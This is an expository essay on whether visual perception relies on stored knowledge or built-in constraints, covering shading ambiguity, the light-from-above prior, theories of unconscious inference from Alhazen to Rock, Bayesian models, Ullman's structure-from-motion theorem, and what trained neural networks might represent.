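# Does sensible perception need stored knowledge? Unconscious inference, built-in constraints and trained neural networks

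## Why an image alone does not settle what is seen

Visual perception begins when light passes through the lens of the eye and forms an image on the retina, a thin sheet of light-sensitive cells. This image is a pattern of brighter and darker patches with no depth. People nevertheless see solid things at various distances, and psychologists and philosophers disagree about how this happens. Some think the visual system draws on stored knowledge of the world. Others think its circuitry is structured so that it gives sensible results without such knowledge.

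A grey disc that is bright at the top and fades evenly to dark at the bottom could be a picture of a bump lit from above or a hollow lit from below. Both are possible because the upper wall of a hollow faces a lamp beneath it. Under ordinary lighting, people see a bump. Scientific American's *Seeing Is Believing*, a column on illusions of shading, describes two ways to reverse this. Readers who turn the page upside down see hollows instead of bumps. So do readers who leave the page upright and look at it from between their legs, as though the sun had moved with their heads.

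The preference is fairly precise. In *Effects of Specular Highlights on Perceived Surface Convexity*, the light direction that best fitted observers' answers lay on average only three degrees away from straight overhead, though with a broad spread around it. Nor does it depend on the head alone: Barnett-Cowan, Ernst and Bülthoff (2018), in *Gravity-dependent change in the ‘light-from-above’ prior*, used a robot arm to tilt seven men into various positions and found that the direction of gravity matters too. (A "prior", in a Bayesian model, is the probability that a hypothesis has before the present evidence comes in. Vision scientists use the word for any standing assumption of this sort.)

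### One image, many scenes

Underdetermination means that one image is compatible with many different scenes. This is true of every image, not just the disc, and the reason is geometrical. If an eye is at the origin and looks along the Z axis, a point at (X, Y, Z) lands on the image at (fX/Z, fY/Z), where f is the distance from the lens to the image. Multiplying all three coordinates by two, or by any other positive number, leaves the image position unchanged because the factor cancels. All the points along one line of sight therefore share one spot in the image, which is why a child close by and an adult farther away can take up the same amount of retina.

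A mapping of this kind cannot be inverted because it is many-to-one, so the output alone does not pick out a single input. In *Is Vision Continuous with Cognition?* (1999), the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn pointed out that infinitely many three-dimensional arrangements correspond to any one flat image. Sharper eyes would not help, since the missing number never reached the retina.

Shading has an ambiguity of its own, and for the disc it is possible to write it down. Describe a surface by its height at each point, and let p and q be its slopes in the horizontal and vertical directions of the picture. Let the light come from the direction (a, b, c), where c is the part that points towards the viewer. If the surface is matt and throws no shadows on itself, its brightness at each point is

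ρ (c − ap − bq) / √(1 + p² + q²),

where ρ is the share of light that the surface reflects. Turn the surface inside out, so that the bump becomes a hollow: p and q change sign. Then move the light to the opposite side, so that a and b change sign as well. The products ap and bq stay as they were, and so does the square root. Every point keeps its old brightness, and the two pictures are identical.

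*Multistable Shape from Shading Emerges from Patch Diffusion* (Han, Zickler and Nishino, 2024) lists several more ambiguities. When the light is unknown, many flattened and tilted versions of a surface can produce the same image, and a small curved patch generally has four possible shapes (a bump, a hollow and two saddles). Even when the light is known, all surface directions at the same angle to it are equally bright, so each point still has a cone of possible directions. *A Theory of Shape Reconstruction from Heat Conduction and Shading* (2026) addresses this by also measuring how heat spreads through the object. Heat alone doesn't determine whether each point bulges or dips, but combined with shading under a known light, it usually leaves one answer, except in special cases such as a light shining from straight in front.

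Colour poses the same difficulty in a simpler form. Hatfield (2001) explains in *Perception as Unconscious Inference* that the light reaching the eye from a surface is the product of the light falling on it and the share it reflects. The product alone is not enough to determine the two factors, so a white sheet in shade and a grey sheet in sunlight can send the same light to the eye.

Yet people see one scene for each image, and usually the right one, except with a few figures that flip back and forth, such as the line drawing of a transparent cube. With no second measurement available, something other than the image has to narrow the choice.

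### Holding the information, or having the right wiring

The disc is probably seen as a bump because light usually comes from above. It is less clear whether a system must store that information to settle on "bump", or if it is enough that its wiring produces that answer.

Machines that handle coins can work in either way. A vending machine may measure a coin's diameter and look it up in a stored table. The table is *encoded knowledge*, which is information held in an internal state that the system consults or operates on when it processes an input. A simple coin sorter has a sloping track with a row of holes, from smallest to largest, and each coin rolls along until it drops through the first hole wide enough for it. The sorter works because coins of different values have different diameters, but it contains no record of that fact. This is an *embodied constraint*, meaning a regularity that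 a system's wiring or physical structure conforms to although no internal state represents it. When the mint issues a new coin, a technician can edit the vending machine's table but has to drill a new hole in the sorter.

Nothing in the coin sorter reads the holes, though each hole's width could be said to represent the width of a coin. The coin just falls. Still, the line between stored knowledge and built-in constraints is less sharp than these machines make it seem, and much of the argument about vision is about where to draw it.

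A visual system with encoded knowledge would have a state that represents the direction of the light, with "above" as its default. It would combine that state with the shading. Since the top of the disc is bright and bright parts face the light, it would infer that the top faces upwards and the surface bulges. A system with an embodied constraint could be much simpler. It could compare the top of the disc with the bottom and output "bump" when the top is brighter, without representing the direction of the light. Both systems give the same answer, and brain recordings do not easily distinguish them either. Scientific American reports that some cells in the visual cortex fire when an observer sees bumps and others only for hollows, but such cells could be the output stage of either system.

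In two experiments reported in *Distinct processes of lighting priors for lightness and 3-D shape perception*, Kobayashi, Zavagno and Morikawa (2021) had the same people judge shapes and judge how light or dark surfaces were, then worked out which light direction each set of answers implied. The direction was well to the left for shape and almost directly overhead for lightness. This difference counts somewhat against the idea that vision uses one stored record of where light comes from for both tasks, but it fits two stored records or two pieces of wiring equally well.

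The other result suggests the opposite. Proulx (2014), in *The perception of shape from shading in a new light*, printed shaded discs on paper and showed them in a dark room with one lamp below them. Six of the 14 observers now gave answers consistent with light from below. In another group, for whom a board kept the beam off the paper, seven of nine mostly did the same. A detector that only compared top with bottom could not produce these answers, so something in these observers was taking the light into account. The groups were small, though. People can also see how a room is lit, so the result does not show that reasoning, or anything else outside vision, was involved.

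### Learned, conscious and encoded are different things

We can ask whether the principle about light is learned or innate, whether it is conscious, and whether it is encoded, but answering one of these questions does not answer the others.

There is decent evidence on whether the assumption that light comes from above is learned. Colombo (2017), in *Bayesian cognitive science, predictive brains, and the nativism debate*, describes an experiment in which Wayne Hershberger raised chickens in cages lit from below. The birds still behaved as though light came from above, which suggests that the assumption was innate. It is more flexible in people. Adams, Graf and Ernst (2004), in *Experience can change the 'light-from-above' prior*, had adults feel shapes as well as look at them, and made what they felt consistent with light from the side. Afterwards, the adults' judgements of shape had shifted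 towards side lighting, and the shift carried over to a task in which they judged which side of an object was lighter.

Years at work can have a similar effect. Surveyors at the Ordnance Survey, Britain's mapping agency, work with aerial photographs that have north at the top. Because the sun in Britain shines from the south, the ground in these photographs is lit from the bottom of the page. Skog, Meese and colleagues (2024), in *Classification images for aerial images capture visual expertise for binocular disparity*, asked six surveyors and six novices to tell hedges from ditches in 10,000 very noisy images, and found that the surveyors were less inclined to assume light from above. Whatever childhood contributes to this bias seems to come fairly early, since Croydon, Karaminis and colleagues (2017), in *The light-from-above prior is intact in autistic children*, found that it did not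 grow between the age of seven and adulthood.

Whether the principle is learned or innate does not decide whether it is encoded. Practice can add stored information, but it can also change how a mechanism works without storing any. Pylyshyn denies that this part of vision consults knowledge, yet he accepts that it changes with the statistics of what the eyes take in. An innate principle could also be encoded. Colombo notes that some nativists hold that people are born with whole bodies of knowledge in the form of mental representations.

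Consciousness is easier to deal with, because hardly anyone in the dispute thinks that the principle is conscious. The American astronomer David Rittenhouse wrote in 1786, in a passage that Proulx quotes, that a person entering a room takes in at a glance where the light comes from, does not notice having done so, and judges accordingly. People are aware of what vision delivers and not of the processing behind it, a point that LibreTexts' *The Transparency of Visual Processing* traces through theories which otherwise have little in common. The processing is also quick. The entry on unconscious inference in the OECS, an online encyclopedia of cognitive science, allows it between a tenth and a third of a second. So introspection is no use as a judge: silently looking something up and simply being wired to respond would feel the same from the inside. (The vending machine is not conscious of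 its table either.)

### Why the question returns for trained networks

An artificial neural network is a large collection of simple units, usually arranged in layers. Each unit takes in numbers, multiplies each one by a *weight* (the strength of that connection), adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. The result is the unit's *activation*, which serves as input to units further on. To set the weights, a training program runs the network on many examples, measures how far each output is from the desired one, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. After training, the weights normally stay the same, while the activations are computed afresh for each image.

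Suppose a network has a single unit with two inputs, the brightness of the top half of a disc and the brightness of the bottom half. If it is trained to distinguish bumps from hollows under light that always comes from above, it will learn a positive weight for the top and a negative one for the bottom, so that a high activation means "bump". If the light always comes from below, the signs will be reversed. This raises the old question of whether the two weights amount to information about light that the network *holds*. This time no engineer can answer it by pointing to a rule, because nobody wrote one.

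Real networks do learn such habits. Han and colleagues trained two copies of a small network on the same shapes. One copy saw pictures lit equally often from above and below, while the other saw pictures lit from above 80 per cent of the time. They took 50 samples from each copy for an image that looks like a hollow if the light is overhead. The copy trained with even lighting produced a balance of bumps and hollows, while the other favoured hollows, as people do. *Outdoor inverse rendering from a single image using multiview self-supervision* (2021) describes a network trained on outdoor, mostly urban photographs. Given a picture of shaded plates, unlike anything in its training, it produced all bumps for one version and all hollows for the other, and estimated light from the top both times. The network outputs an estimate of the lighting, so at least something in it represents light. It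 remains unclear whether the network uses this estimate to determine shape or only produces it alongside the shape.

Answering sensibly in one task does not guarantee sensible answers in another. *Where Did the Light Come From?* (2026) tested 19 open vision-language models, which take in images and text and answer in text, and leading proprietary ones. The models could identify the direction of a visible shadow with accuracy well above chance. But when they were asked whether a shadow was physically consistent with its scene, only Gemini-3.1-pro did better than guessing, and it still did far worse than people.

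The OECS entry predicts that looking inside artificial networks would most likely reveal computations equivalent to inferences. This is a guess, but researchers can check it more directly than they can in a brain, because they can read every weight and activation in a network and change any of them to observe the effect.

### An old dispute and three tests

The idea that judgement enters into seeing goes back at least to Ptolemy, who argued in his *Optics* around the year 160 that people perceive an object's size from the angle it fills at the eye together with its distance. Around 1030 the Arab scholar Alhazen (Ibn al-Haytham) described this judgement, which he thought had become so habitual and quick that nobody notices making it. Hatfield traces the idea forward to the German physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz, who in the 1860s gave the theory its modern form and its name,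 unconscious inference. In the 1950s the American psychologist Jerome Bruner and the "New Look" movement argued that needs and expectations also affect perception. Their experiments suggested, for instance, that hungry people more readily see food. In work on computer vision published in 1982, David Marr proposed resolving underdetermination through general constraints built into the processing, and in 1999 Pylyshyn used this work to argue that a large part of vision is unaffected by what the perceiver knows or wants.

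Pylyshyn's argument contains three tests for whether the visual system follows a principle by inference from knowledge or because of a constraint in its wiring. The first is whether anything outside the visual system, such as ordinary reasoning, can use the principle. The second is whether what people see changes when they learn that the principle fails for the scene in front of them. The third is whether appealing to knowledge explains anything more if wiring alone would produce the same percepts.

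## The case for unconscious inference from stored knowledge

A theory that treats perception as inference has to say what the inference consists of, or it is only a comparison. According to Hatfield, a full theory must state the premises, explain how the visual system comes to have them, describe the step from premises to conclusion, and explain why reaching that conclusion amounts to seeing something. Alhazen, Helmholtz and the American psychologist Irvin Rock each worked out such a theory. They disagreed mainly about the step from premises to conclusion, and the perceived size of distant objects is a good case for comparing their theories.

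### Three accounts of how people see size

A man 1.8 metres tall standing 10 metres away fills an angle of about 0.18 radians at the eye, or roughly ten degrees. If he walks on to 20 metres, the angle halves, but he doesn't seem to shrink. At angles this small, an object's size is very nearly its distance multiplied by its angle in radians, which gives 1.8 metres at both distances. A visual system that had the angle, the distance and this rule could therefore work out his height. The angle and distance would be premises for this occasion, the rule would be a premise for every occasion, and the height would be the conclusion.

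Alhazen thought that the sense of sight takes in only light and colour, along with the direction they come from. Everything else, including size, is judged by the same faculty that people use to reason about anything. He held that its perceptual judgements are equivalent to syllogisms, in which a universal premise and a particular one together yield a conclusion. To explain how people can make such inferences without reciting syllogisms, he gave an example from conversation. When someone exclaims that a sword is very effective, the listener understands at once that it is sharp. The listener relies on the premise that every effective sword is sharp, but does not put it into words or set the premises in order. Alhazen thought that judgements of size are just as quick and wordless.

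Helmholtz kept the form of the syllogism but thought that learned associations carry it out. The Irish philosopher George Berkeley had argued in 1709 that people perceive distance through such associations and do not reason about it at all. They learn that certain feelings in the eye muscles go with certain distances because the two regularly occur together. Unlike Berkeley, Helmholtz called the result an inference. He supposed that each nerve fibre from the retina delivers a sensation with its own marker, which has no spatial meaning at first. By moving about and touching things, the observer finds that light on the right side of the retina comes from objects on the left (the lens reverses the image). Many such cases leave behind an association, which serves as the universal premise.

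That makes the inference inductive, and Helmholtz compared the learning to scientists testing hypotheses. He thought the conclusion was an image of an object, not a sentence about it. For size, the standing premise would be a set of associations between visual angle, signs of distance and how big things have turned out to be.

In the 1980s, Rock replaced Helmholtz's association with deduction. In his theory, the visual system describes what reaches the eye in an internal language with its own symbols and grammar. One description gives an object's visual angle, another gives its apparent distance, and an unconsciously known rule states how the two determine its size. The system applies the rule by formal logic to produce a percept, which Rock took to be picture-like. He left open whether such rules are learned or innate. Rock's theory is the clearest example of encoded knowledge because something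 in the system represents the rule. Helmholtz's associations are harder to classify because they preserve the effects of experience, but no part of the system has to read them.

### Rock's evidence

Rock's best evidence comes from displays in which what people see looks like the solution to a puzzle. Many of these involve apparent motion. When one dot flashes and disappears, and a second dot flashes somewhere else a moment later, people see a single dot move across the gap. A popular explanation was that the flashes set off brain cells that normally respond when something moves across the retina. Rock proposed instead that people see motion because it solves the problem of why one dot disappeared just as another appeared. Objects seldom vanish while someone is looking at them, so the dot has probably moved.

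*Rational Processes in Perception* (Gilchrist and Rock, 1981) reports several results that support this idea. In one experiment from 1962, observers moved their eyes back and forth in time with the flashes, so that both dots fell on the same central part of the retina. Nothing moved across the retina, but most observers still saw motion. The idea also explains why the effect disappears when the dots alternate slowly. A dot that crossed the gap slowly would be visible along the way, but observers see no dot in the gap.

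In the most striking experiment, which Sigman and Rock published in 1974, a rectangle slid back and forth, covering each of two dots in turn. The dots appeared and disappeared at the right places and times for apparent motion, but observers rarely saw them move. Instead, they saw two stationary dots with a rectangle passing over them.

To check whether the sliding rectangle simply distracted people, the experimenters let it slide too far, so that it no longer covered the place where the dot had been, and kept the dot invisible by other means. The rectangle could no longer explain the dot's absence, and observers saw the dots move again. Another control changed how solid the rectangle looked. In one version, slanting lines inside it stayed still and matched the lines in the background, which made it look like a hollow wire frame, and most people saw the dots move. When the lines travelled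 with the rectangle, it looked opaque and the motion disappeared. A last version used only corner pieces, arranged so that people seemed to see a rectangle. The great majority then saw no motion, but most saw it again when the experimenters rotated the pieces, which destroyed the imaginary rectangle.

Gilchrist and Rock point out that people could have seen a rectangle sliding one way while a dot jumped the other, which would also fit the display. They suggest that the visual system instead interprets the dots as covered because one cause then explains every change, whereas the alternative requires two movements that happen to be synchronized.

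They also mention the difficulty that guinea pigs whose cortex had been removed seemed to respond to apparent motion, as did newborn fish and insects, which are unlikely to be solving problems. They reply that there are probably two kinds of apparent motion. One works over very short distances and relies on motion-detecting cells, and the other works over longer distances and is intelligent. This is reasonable, but it means that a mechanism without reasoning can produce at least some of the effect.

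Gilchrist and Rock make a similar argument about *lightness*, the shade of grey that a surface appears to have. Here they disagree with Helmholtz's view that the visual system works out a surface's shade by allowing for the light that falls on it. They object that the eye receives only the product of shade and illumination. The visual system can instead use the ratio of light on either side of an edge, since the ratio between a page and its print stays the same when the lamp gets brighter. However, some edges are changes of pigment and others are the borders of shadows, and a ratio across a shadow's border gives the wrong shade. Their results fit the rule that people judge a surface against its neighbours in the same plane.

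To test this, Gilchrist built a display with a horizontal white square and a vertical black one. A black tab stuck out from the white square into space, and a white tab stuck up from the black square. The horizontal surfaces received about 30 times as much light as the vertical ones, just enough for both tabs to send the same amount of light to the eye. With both eyes open, observers saw the layout correctly. They matched the white tab to 8.0 and the black tab to 3.0 on the Munsell scale, which runs from 0 for black to 10 for white.

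But the tabs were trapezoids, and with one eye closed each seemed to lie in the other plane. The matches then changed to 3.75 for the white tab and 7.75 for the black one. The white paper looked nearly black because it seemed to lie flat instead of standing up, although the pattern of light was the same. A theory in which neighbouring retinal cells simply dampen each other cannot explain this, because it predicts the same shades in both conditions.

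Depth and opacity depend on each other in the same way in a figure devised by the Italian psychologist Gaetano Kanizsa. Four black discs, each with a quarter cut out, are placed so that the cuts form the corners of a square. People see a white square lying on top of four whole discs, and they see its edges continue across the blank paper between them. A stereoscope, which gives each eye a slightly different picture, can make the square appear nearer or farther away. The square looks opaque when it appears in front of the discs, but when it appears behind them, it looks like a square seen through four round holes, and the edges between the holes disappear. Both appearances make sense, because a near surface hides what is behind it and a far one shows only through gaps.

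In all these displays, one aspect of what people see depends on another. The motion they see depends on whether a rectangle looks solid, and the shade they see depends on where a surface seems to lie. This is strong evidence against theories that tie each aspect of perception directly to the pattern on the retina. It is weaker evidence for stored rules, because the same dependence could arise if circuits that compute depth fed into circuits that compute shade.

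### The Bayesian version

Many vision scientists now state the theory in terms of probability instead of logic. Bayes' theorem gives the probability of a hypothesis h after some evidence e has come in:

P(h | e) = P(e | h) × P(h) / P(e).

P(h) is the prior, P(e | h) is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and P(e) is the probability of the evidence overall. The prior and P(e | h) replace the old premises, and the theorem the rule.

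Suppose that only two scenes can produce the disc that is bright at the top, a bump lit from above and a hollow lit from below, and that each always produces it. Suppose also that light comes from above with probability 0.9, that bumps and hollows are equally common, and that shape and lighting are independent.

| Scene | Prior probability | Probability of this image | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
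| Bump, lit from above | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 | 1 | 0.45 |
| Bump, lit from below | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Hollow, lit from above | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| Hollow, lit from below | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 |

The products add up to 0.5, which is P(e). The probability of a bump is therefore 0.45 / 0.5, or 0.9.

In the model, other knowledge can offset the assumption about light. If hollows were nine times as common as bumps, the two products would both be 0.09, and the disc would be equally likely to be either. If the shapes were equally common again but the disc's outline were ten times as likely for a hollow as for a bump, the odds in favour of a bump would fall from 9:1 to 9:10, making a hollow slightly more likely. Ritchie (2022), in *Recognizing why vision is inferential*, notes a similar effect in actual perception, where shadows, highlights and the shape of the outline easily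 override the preference for light from above.

People don't see a disc as 90 per cent bump, however. A Bayesian model needs another step that picks a single interpretation, and modellers often design this step to take into account how bad different mistakes would be. *Unconscious Inference Theories of Cognitive Achievement* (Ludwig and Munroe, 2020) objects that choosing this way is no longer an inference about what is there. It compares the choice to Pascal's wager, in which a person decides that belief in God is worth having without finding any evidence that God exists. The objection doesn't apply to models that pick the most probable scene.

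Ritchie's more general worry is that a Bayesian model describes which percepts go with which images, and many different processes could produce the same pairing. A mechanism that compared the top of the disc with the bottom, and had no record of any probabilities, could match the table. Some philosophers argue that the success of these models is a reason to believe that brains contain states with those probabilities. Others treat the models only as useful for prediction. Ritchie thinks the answer depends on the details of each case, and that for the disc they favour a built-in constraint, because the visual system seems to be combining cues that are all present at the time. The strongest evidence for stored knowledge is Adams and her colleagues' finding that the preference changes with experience, although a built-in constraint might also be adjustable.

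### Is it literally inference?

Kiefer (2017), in *Literal Perceptual Inference*, argues that perception is inference in the ordinary sense. The argument starts from a deliberately undemanding account of inference, taken from the philosopher Gilbert Harman, on which people seldom reason by working through a syllogism. Suppose someone who believes P, and that if P then Q, discovers that Q is false. They have to give up at least one of the two beliefs, but logic doesn't determine which. Harman holds that people revise their whole set of beliefs to make it more coherent and explain more, while changing as little as they can. Kiefer adds that a revision is rational if it tends to lead from truths to truths. It doesn't have to be conscious, since people sometimes fall asleep over a problem and wake up with the solution.

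Kiefer then argues that certain neural networks do exactly this. The clearest example is a network that Geoffrey Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski described in 1983. Each unit is either on or off and stands for a proposition, which counts as true when the unit is on. A unit turns on with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−x)),

where x is the sum of its weighted inputs, adjusted by a threshold of its own. Bayes' theorem takes the same form if x is

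ln [P(H) / P(not H)] + ln [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)].

So the threshold can encode the prior odds of a hypothesis, and a connection's weight can encode how strongly a piece of evidence supports that hypothesis.

The disc example needs only one unit, for "bump". Bumps and hollows are equally common, so the first term is ln 1, or 0. A bright top has probability 0.9 if the shape is a bump and 0.1 if it is a hollow, so the second term is ln 9, or about 2.2. Putting 2.2 into the formula gives 0.9, the same answer as before.

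In the full network, the units influence one another in both directions until the network settles into a state of low "energy". The energy measures how badly the current hypotheses fit the input and each other. Lowering it is therefore a physical version of making one's beliefs more coherent. Kiefer makes a similar case for more recent *predictive processing* models, in which the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and passes on only the errors.

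The one-unit example also shows the limits of this defence. The number 2.2 reflects the fact that light usually comes from above, but no unit stands for the light. Kiefer describes a network's weights as its long-term knowledge, but doubts that simple one-way networks contain genuine representations at all. Kiefer also says it does not matter whether a principle such as "light comes from above" is a belief or some lesser state, as long as the representations people can be aware of are linked by inferences. So the argument could succeed without showing that vision stores the principle about light anywhere.

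Such a broad definition also risks counting everything as inference. Kanizsa, whose figure inference theorists often cite, disliked the theory for a related reason. In a passage that Ritchie quotes, he objects that it always offers a ready explanation and so removes the desire to investigate. Kiefer answers the charge of triviality by saying that inference requires states that can be true or false, which not every system has. A network has such states if its parts are related to each other as things in the world are, much as points on a map are arranged like the places they stand for.

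Much of the disagreement with Pylyshyn is also about what "inference" means. He denies that inference explains the apparent intelligence of *early vision*, his name for the part of vision that works out surfaces and shapes before a person recognises any objects. He thinks evidence like Rock's shows that certain regularities of optics and geometry have been "compiled into the visual system". In a commentary on his article, the vision scientists Manish Singh and Donald Hoffman objected that this denial assumes a narrow sense of "inference".

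The objection has some force. Pylyshyn counts a wide range of processes as rational, including approximation and even guessing, as long as describing the process requires saying what its states are about. He mainly denies that early vision draws on the perceiver's beliefs and goals. Early vision could lack access to those and still reason from premises of its own, as Rock thought.

### Recognising the same thing twice

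Ritchie also defends unconscious inference, but thinks its supporters have focused on the wrong problem. They start from underdetermination, the fact that one image fits many scenes. Recognition poses the reverse problem, because one object produces countless images as the angle, distance and lighting change. Yet a birdwatcher can recognise an osprey in a photograph she has never seen before.

Ritchie argues that recognising an osprey is a problem about induction, because the birdwatcher has to apply what she learned from past ospreys to a view that differs from all of them. Psychologists study recognition in this way, by showing people unfamiliar objects from a few angles and then testing whether they recognise them from others. The disc is different, because the visual system might work out its shape using only what is present now.

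Vision scientists' explanations all involve some kind of matching, in which the visual system builds a representation of the object in view and compares it with stored ones. One common version treats each view as a point in a many-dimensional space, where each dimension is a visible feature. Past experience has marked out a region for ospreys, and a new view that falls inside it counts as an osprey. Ritchie finds the same basic idea on both sides of several long-running disputes, including the one over whether the brain stores objects as three-dimensional models or as collections of views.

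The stored items also behave like representations. When a birdwatcher mistakes a goshawk for an osprey, she activates her representation of ospreys even though no osprey is present, so the representation is about ospreys rather than whatever activates it.

This is a better argument for stored information than underdetermination, because it is hard to see how anyone could recognise an osprey without some record of ospreys. But it does little to show that stored knowledge shapes early vision. Pylyshyn already agrees that recognition uses memory, and places it after early vision. To recognise someone as Ms Jones, he says, we may draw on anything we know about her, including her habits and where she is likely to be.

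Ritchie replies that recognition is still part of perception. It can take as little as 120 milliseconds, and when the duck-rabbit drawing switches from a duck to a rabbit, people seem to see the change rather than just think it. Both points may be true even if memory plays no part in the earlier stage, where the visual system works out the shapes of surfaces.

### What does the inferring, and with which concepts?

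If vision involves inference, something has to carry it out. Alhazen and Descartes attributed it to the ordinary intellect, which let them explain perception by an ability that people were already known to have. But a straight stick looks bent in water even to someone who knows that it is straight. Descartes explained this as a habit of judgement formed in childhood, which an adult can recognise as mistaken but cannot change. Rock and the philosopher Jerry Fodor instead proposed that perception has its own reasoning system, isolated from the rest of the mind. This accounts for why illusions persist even when people know better, and it would also explain why people cannot consciously use the principles that vision follows. Hatfield points out that the theory then needs a second set of rules and concepts, which it can no longer take from what is known about ordinary thought.

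Colour raises a particular problem about concepts. In 1986 Laurence Maloney and Brian Wandell showed how a visual system could estimate the true colours of surfaces under unknown lighting. Their method relies on most natural surfaces and lights being mixtures of a few basic patterns. They described the task as estimating *surface reflectance functions*, which state what share of the light a surface reflects at each wavelength. Taken literally, this description implies that the visual system has the concept of spectral reflectance. Hatfield finds that hard to believe, because physicists arrived at the concept only after Newton, and human colour vision is hundreds of thousands of years older. Even having studied physics would not help an observer if her visual system cannot draw on what she knows.

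One possible reply is that the visual system carries information about reflectance without understanding it. If people experience a certain shade of blue only when a surface reflects light in a certain way, then that experience carries information about the surface's reflectance, just as smoke carries information about fire. Hatfield accepts this but argues that it abandons the theory that perception involves unconscious inference. Nobody thinks that a computer keyboard draws conclusions, although it also transforms information according to rules, and even does so conditionally when someone holds down the shift key.

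Helmholtz avoids the problem because his associations connect sensations and require no concepts. Rock reduces it by giving vision a small vocabulary of terms for properties like tilt, distance and angle. With these terms, a visual system could combine the tilt of a line with the tilt of the head to work out which way is really up. The shaded disc wouldn't require much more, so the problem is far more serious for colour than for shape.

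Kiefer questions whether inference requires concepts. A state that registers the brightness at one point of an image can be right or wrong, and on the minimal account that is enough for it to serve as a premise. A person who says there is an edge 20 degrees from vertical has more elaborate thoughts than a dog that sees the same edge, but both may represent it. Kiefer admits that it is hard to say exactly what such states represent, but adds that the same is true of animals' thoughts generally.

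Ludwig and Munroe think this kind of account requires too little for a process to count as inference. When people infer something, they take their premises to support the conclusion. This separates inference from association and explains why a bad inference is still an inference. If a process inside the visual system infers, then something must take its premises to support its conclusion. That cannot be the person, because the person is unaware of the premises. It would have to be a smaller agent inside the person, traditionally known as a *homunculus*.

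They argue that nothing in the visual system qualifies as an agent with beliefs and concepts. A state is a belief partly because it guides action towards what an agent wants, and parts of the visual system, like lungs, don't want anything. An agent with the concept of an angle can also use it in many situations, but the supposed homunculus would use it for only one job. Even if there were such an agent, a theorist would still have to explain how it reasons. Explaining this by further inferences leads to a regress. If the theorist can explain it without inferences, they could have explained the visual system that way in the first place.

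The last step seems too strong. Nerve cells do not reason, and presumably they explain how a person does a sum, but it is still not pointless to say that the person added two numbers. Ludwig and Munroe can answer that people have other evidence that they do sums, whereas the only evidence for inference in the visual system is that it would explain what people see. This difference does make the inferences harder to establish, but it does not show that they are absent.

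Kiefer thinks that a reliable and rational disposition to move from premises to a conclusion is enough for taking the premises to support it. Ritchie adds that a thinker cannot need a represented rule for every step, because applying each rule would require a further rule, without end. At some point a system must simply be built to move from premises to conclusion. This is a good reply to the demand for a homunculus, but it also means that an inference can rest on the sort of built-in constraint that Pylyshyn has in mind.

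Ludwig and Munroe raise a separate objection to the map-like representations that Kiefer relies on. They observe that the cars in one row of a car park may match those in the next, yet neither row represents the other. A street map represents a city because somebody uses it to find the way, and they see nobody inside the visual system who could use a map.

They accept that vision scientists can keep talking about inference, but suggest calling the processes *ratiomorphic*, the psychologist Egon Brunswik's word for processes that have the structure of reasoning without its content. Thinking of vision in this way still helps to make predictions. For instance, the rule that relates size to distance predicts that people who misjudge distance will also misjudge size. This happens in the Ames room, a distorted room in which a person in one corner looks like a giant beside a person in the other.

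That description would fit a mechanism that only compared the top of the disc with the bottom. It fits Gilchrist and Rock's displays less well, because observers can see and report some of the premises, such as that the rectangle is solid or that the tab is upright, so no homunculus has to hold these premises for them. They cannot report the rule that leads from a solid rectangle to stationary dots, or from an upright tab to a white one, and the experiments do not show whether that rule is stored anywhere.

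## The case for constraints built into the circuitry

From the 1970s, researchers in computer vision found that a visual system could produce the coherence of Rock's displays without applying stored rules, so that coherence is not enough to show that such rules are at work, though Rock took it as a sign of them. The researchers looked for *natural constraints*, general regularities of the physical world, such as the rigidity of most objects, that limit which interpretations a visual system produces. They then devised computations that give sensible answers wherever the regularity holds, although no part of the computation explicitly represents it. Two of these are simple enough to follow in detail, one that recovers the shape of a moving object and one that recovers depth from the small differences between the two eyes' views.

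### Shape from moving dots

Suppose an invisible object covered in dots is turning, and a screen shows only the dots. Any single frame looks like a flat scatter, but when the dots move, people see a solid shape turning in space. Psychologists call this the *kinetic depth effect*, which Hans Wallach and D. N. O'Connell described in 1953.

In 1979 Shimon Ullman proved that three *orthographic* views of four points that do not all lie in one plane determine how the points are arranged in space, provided that the distances between them never change. In orthographic views, the rays of light run parallel and things do not shrink with distance, which is a good approximation for small objects far away. Pylyshyn does not mention that the views determine the arrangement only up to a reflection in the image plane, a qualification included in *A method of obtaining the relative positions of 4 points*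 (Longuet-Higgins, 1991). Swapping near and far for every point and reversing the direction of turning leaves all the views the same. *On Ullman's theorem in computer vision* (Knill and Ramirez-Herran, 2007) shows that extra views cannot remove this ambiguity. It is probably why a turning figure made of dots sometimes seems to switch direction for no reason.

Counting equations gives a rough idea of why three views carry so much information. If one of the four points is taken as the origin, the first view supplies the horizontal and vertical positions of the other three, leaving their three depths unknown. The object may turn in any way between views, and it takes three angles to describe a turn, so the second and third views add six unknown angles. Each of these two views also supplies two coordinates for each of the three points, which gives 12 equations for the nine unknowns.

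With three more equations than unknowns, most sets of images have no solution. If four dots move independently, there is almost never a rigid object whose rotation would produce the same three views. Ullman wrote that "the probability is zero", in a passage that Knill and Ramirez-Herran quote. Real measurements contain errors, so a real system has to accept approximate fits, which makes the probability small instead of zero. Even so, a system that produces a rigid interpretation whenever one fits will seldom produce one for dots that move independently.

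The count does not prove that only one arrangement fits. Take just two views, and let the object turn about a vertical axis through an angle θ. A point at horizontal position x and depth z moves to

x′ = x cos θ + z sin θ,

and its height stays the same. Now choose almost any other angle and put it in place of θ. The formula z = (x′ − x cos θ) / sin θ supplies a depth for each point, and these depths fit both views exactly. With a hundred points besides the origin there would be 200 equations for 103 unknowns, and the shape would still be undetermined. Three views of three points are less hopeless, with eight equations for eight unknowns, but according to Knill and Ramirez-Herran there are typically 64 solutions. The fourth point cuts them down to the two mirror images.

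Ullman's proof needs more than counting. Any two views are flat pictures facing different ways, and if both pass through the origin, they cross along a line. A point's position measured along that line is the same in both pictures. If the point has coordinates (a, b) in one and (a′, b′) in the other, then

αa + βb = γa′ + δb′,

where (α, β) is the direction of the line within the first picture and (γ, δ) its direction within the second. The three points give three equations of this kind, which settle the four numbers apart from a common scale. (If all four points lay in one plane, one equation would follow from the other two, and there would be too much freedom.) Each direction must also have length one. Setting the length of the first fixes the scale, and the second then has the right length only if the points could have moved rigidly. There are three pairs of views, so the same check applies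 three times. These checks are the three surplus equations.

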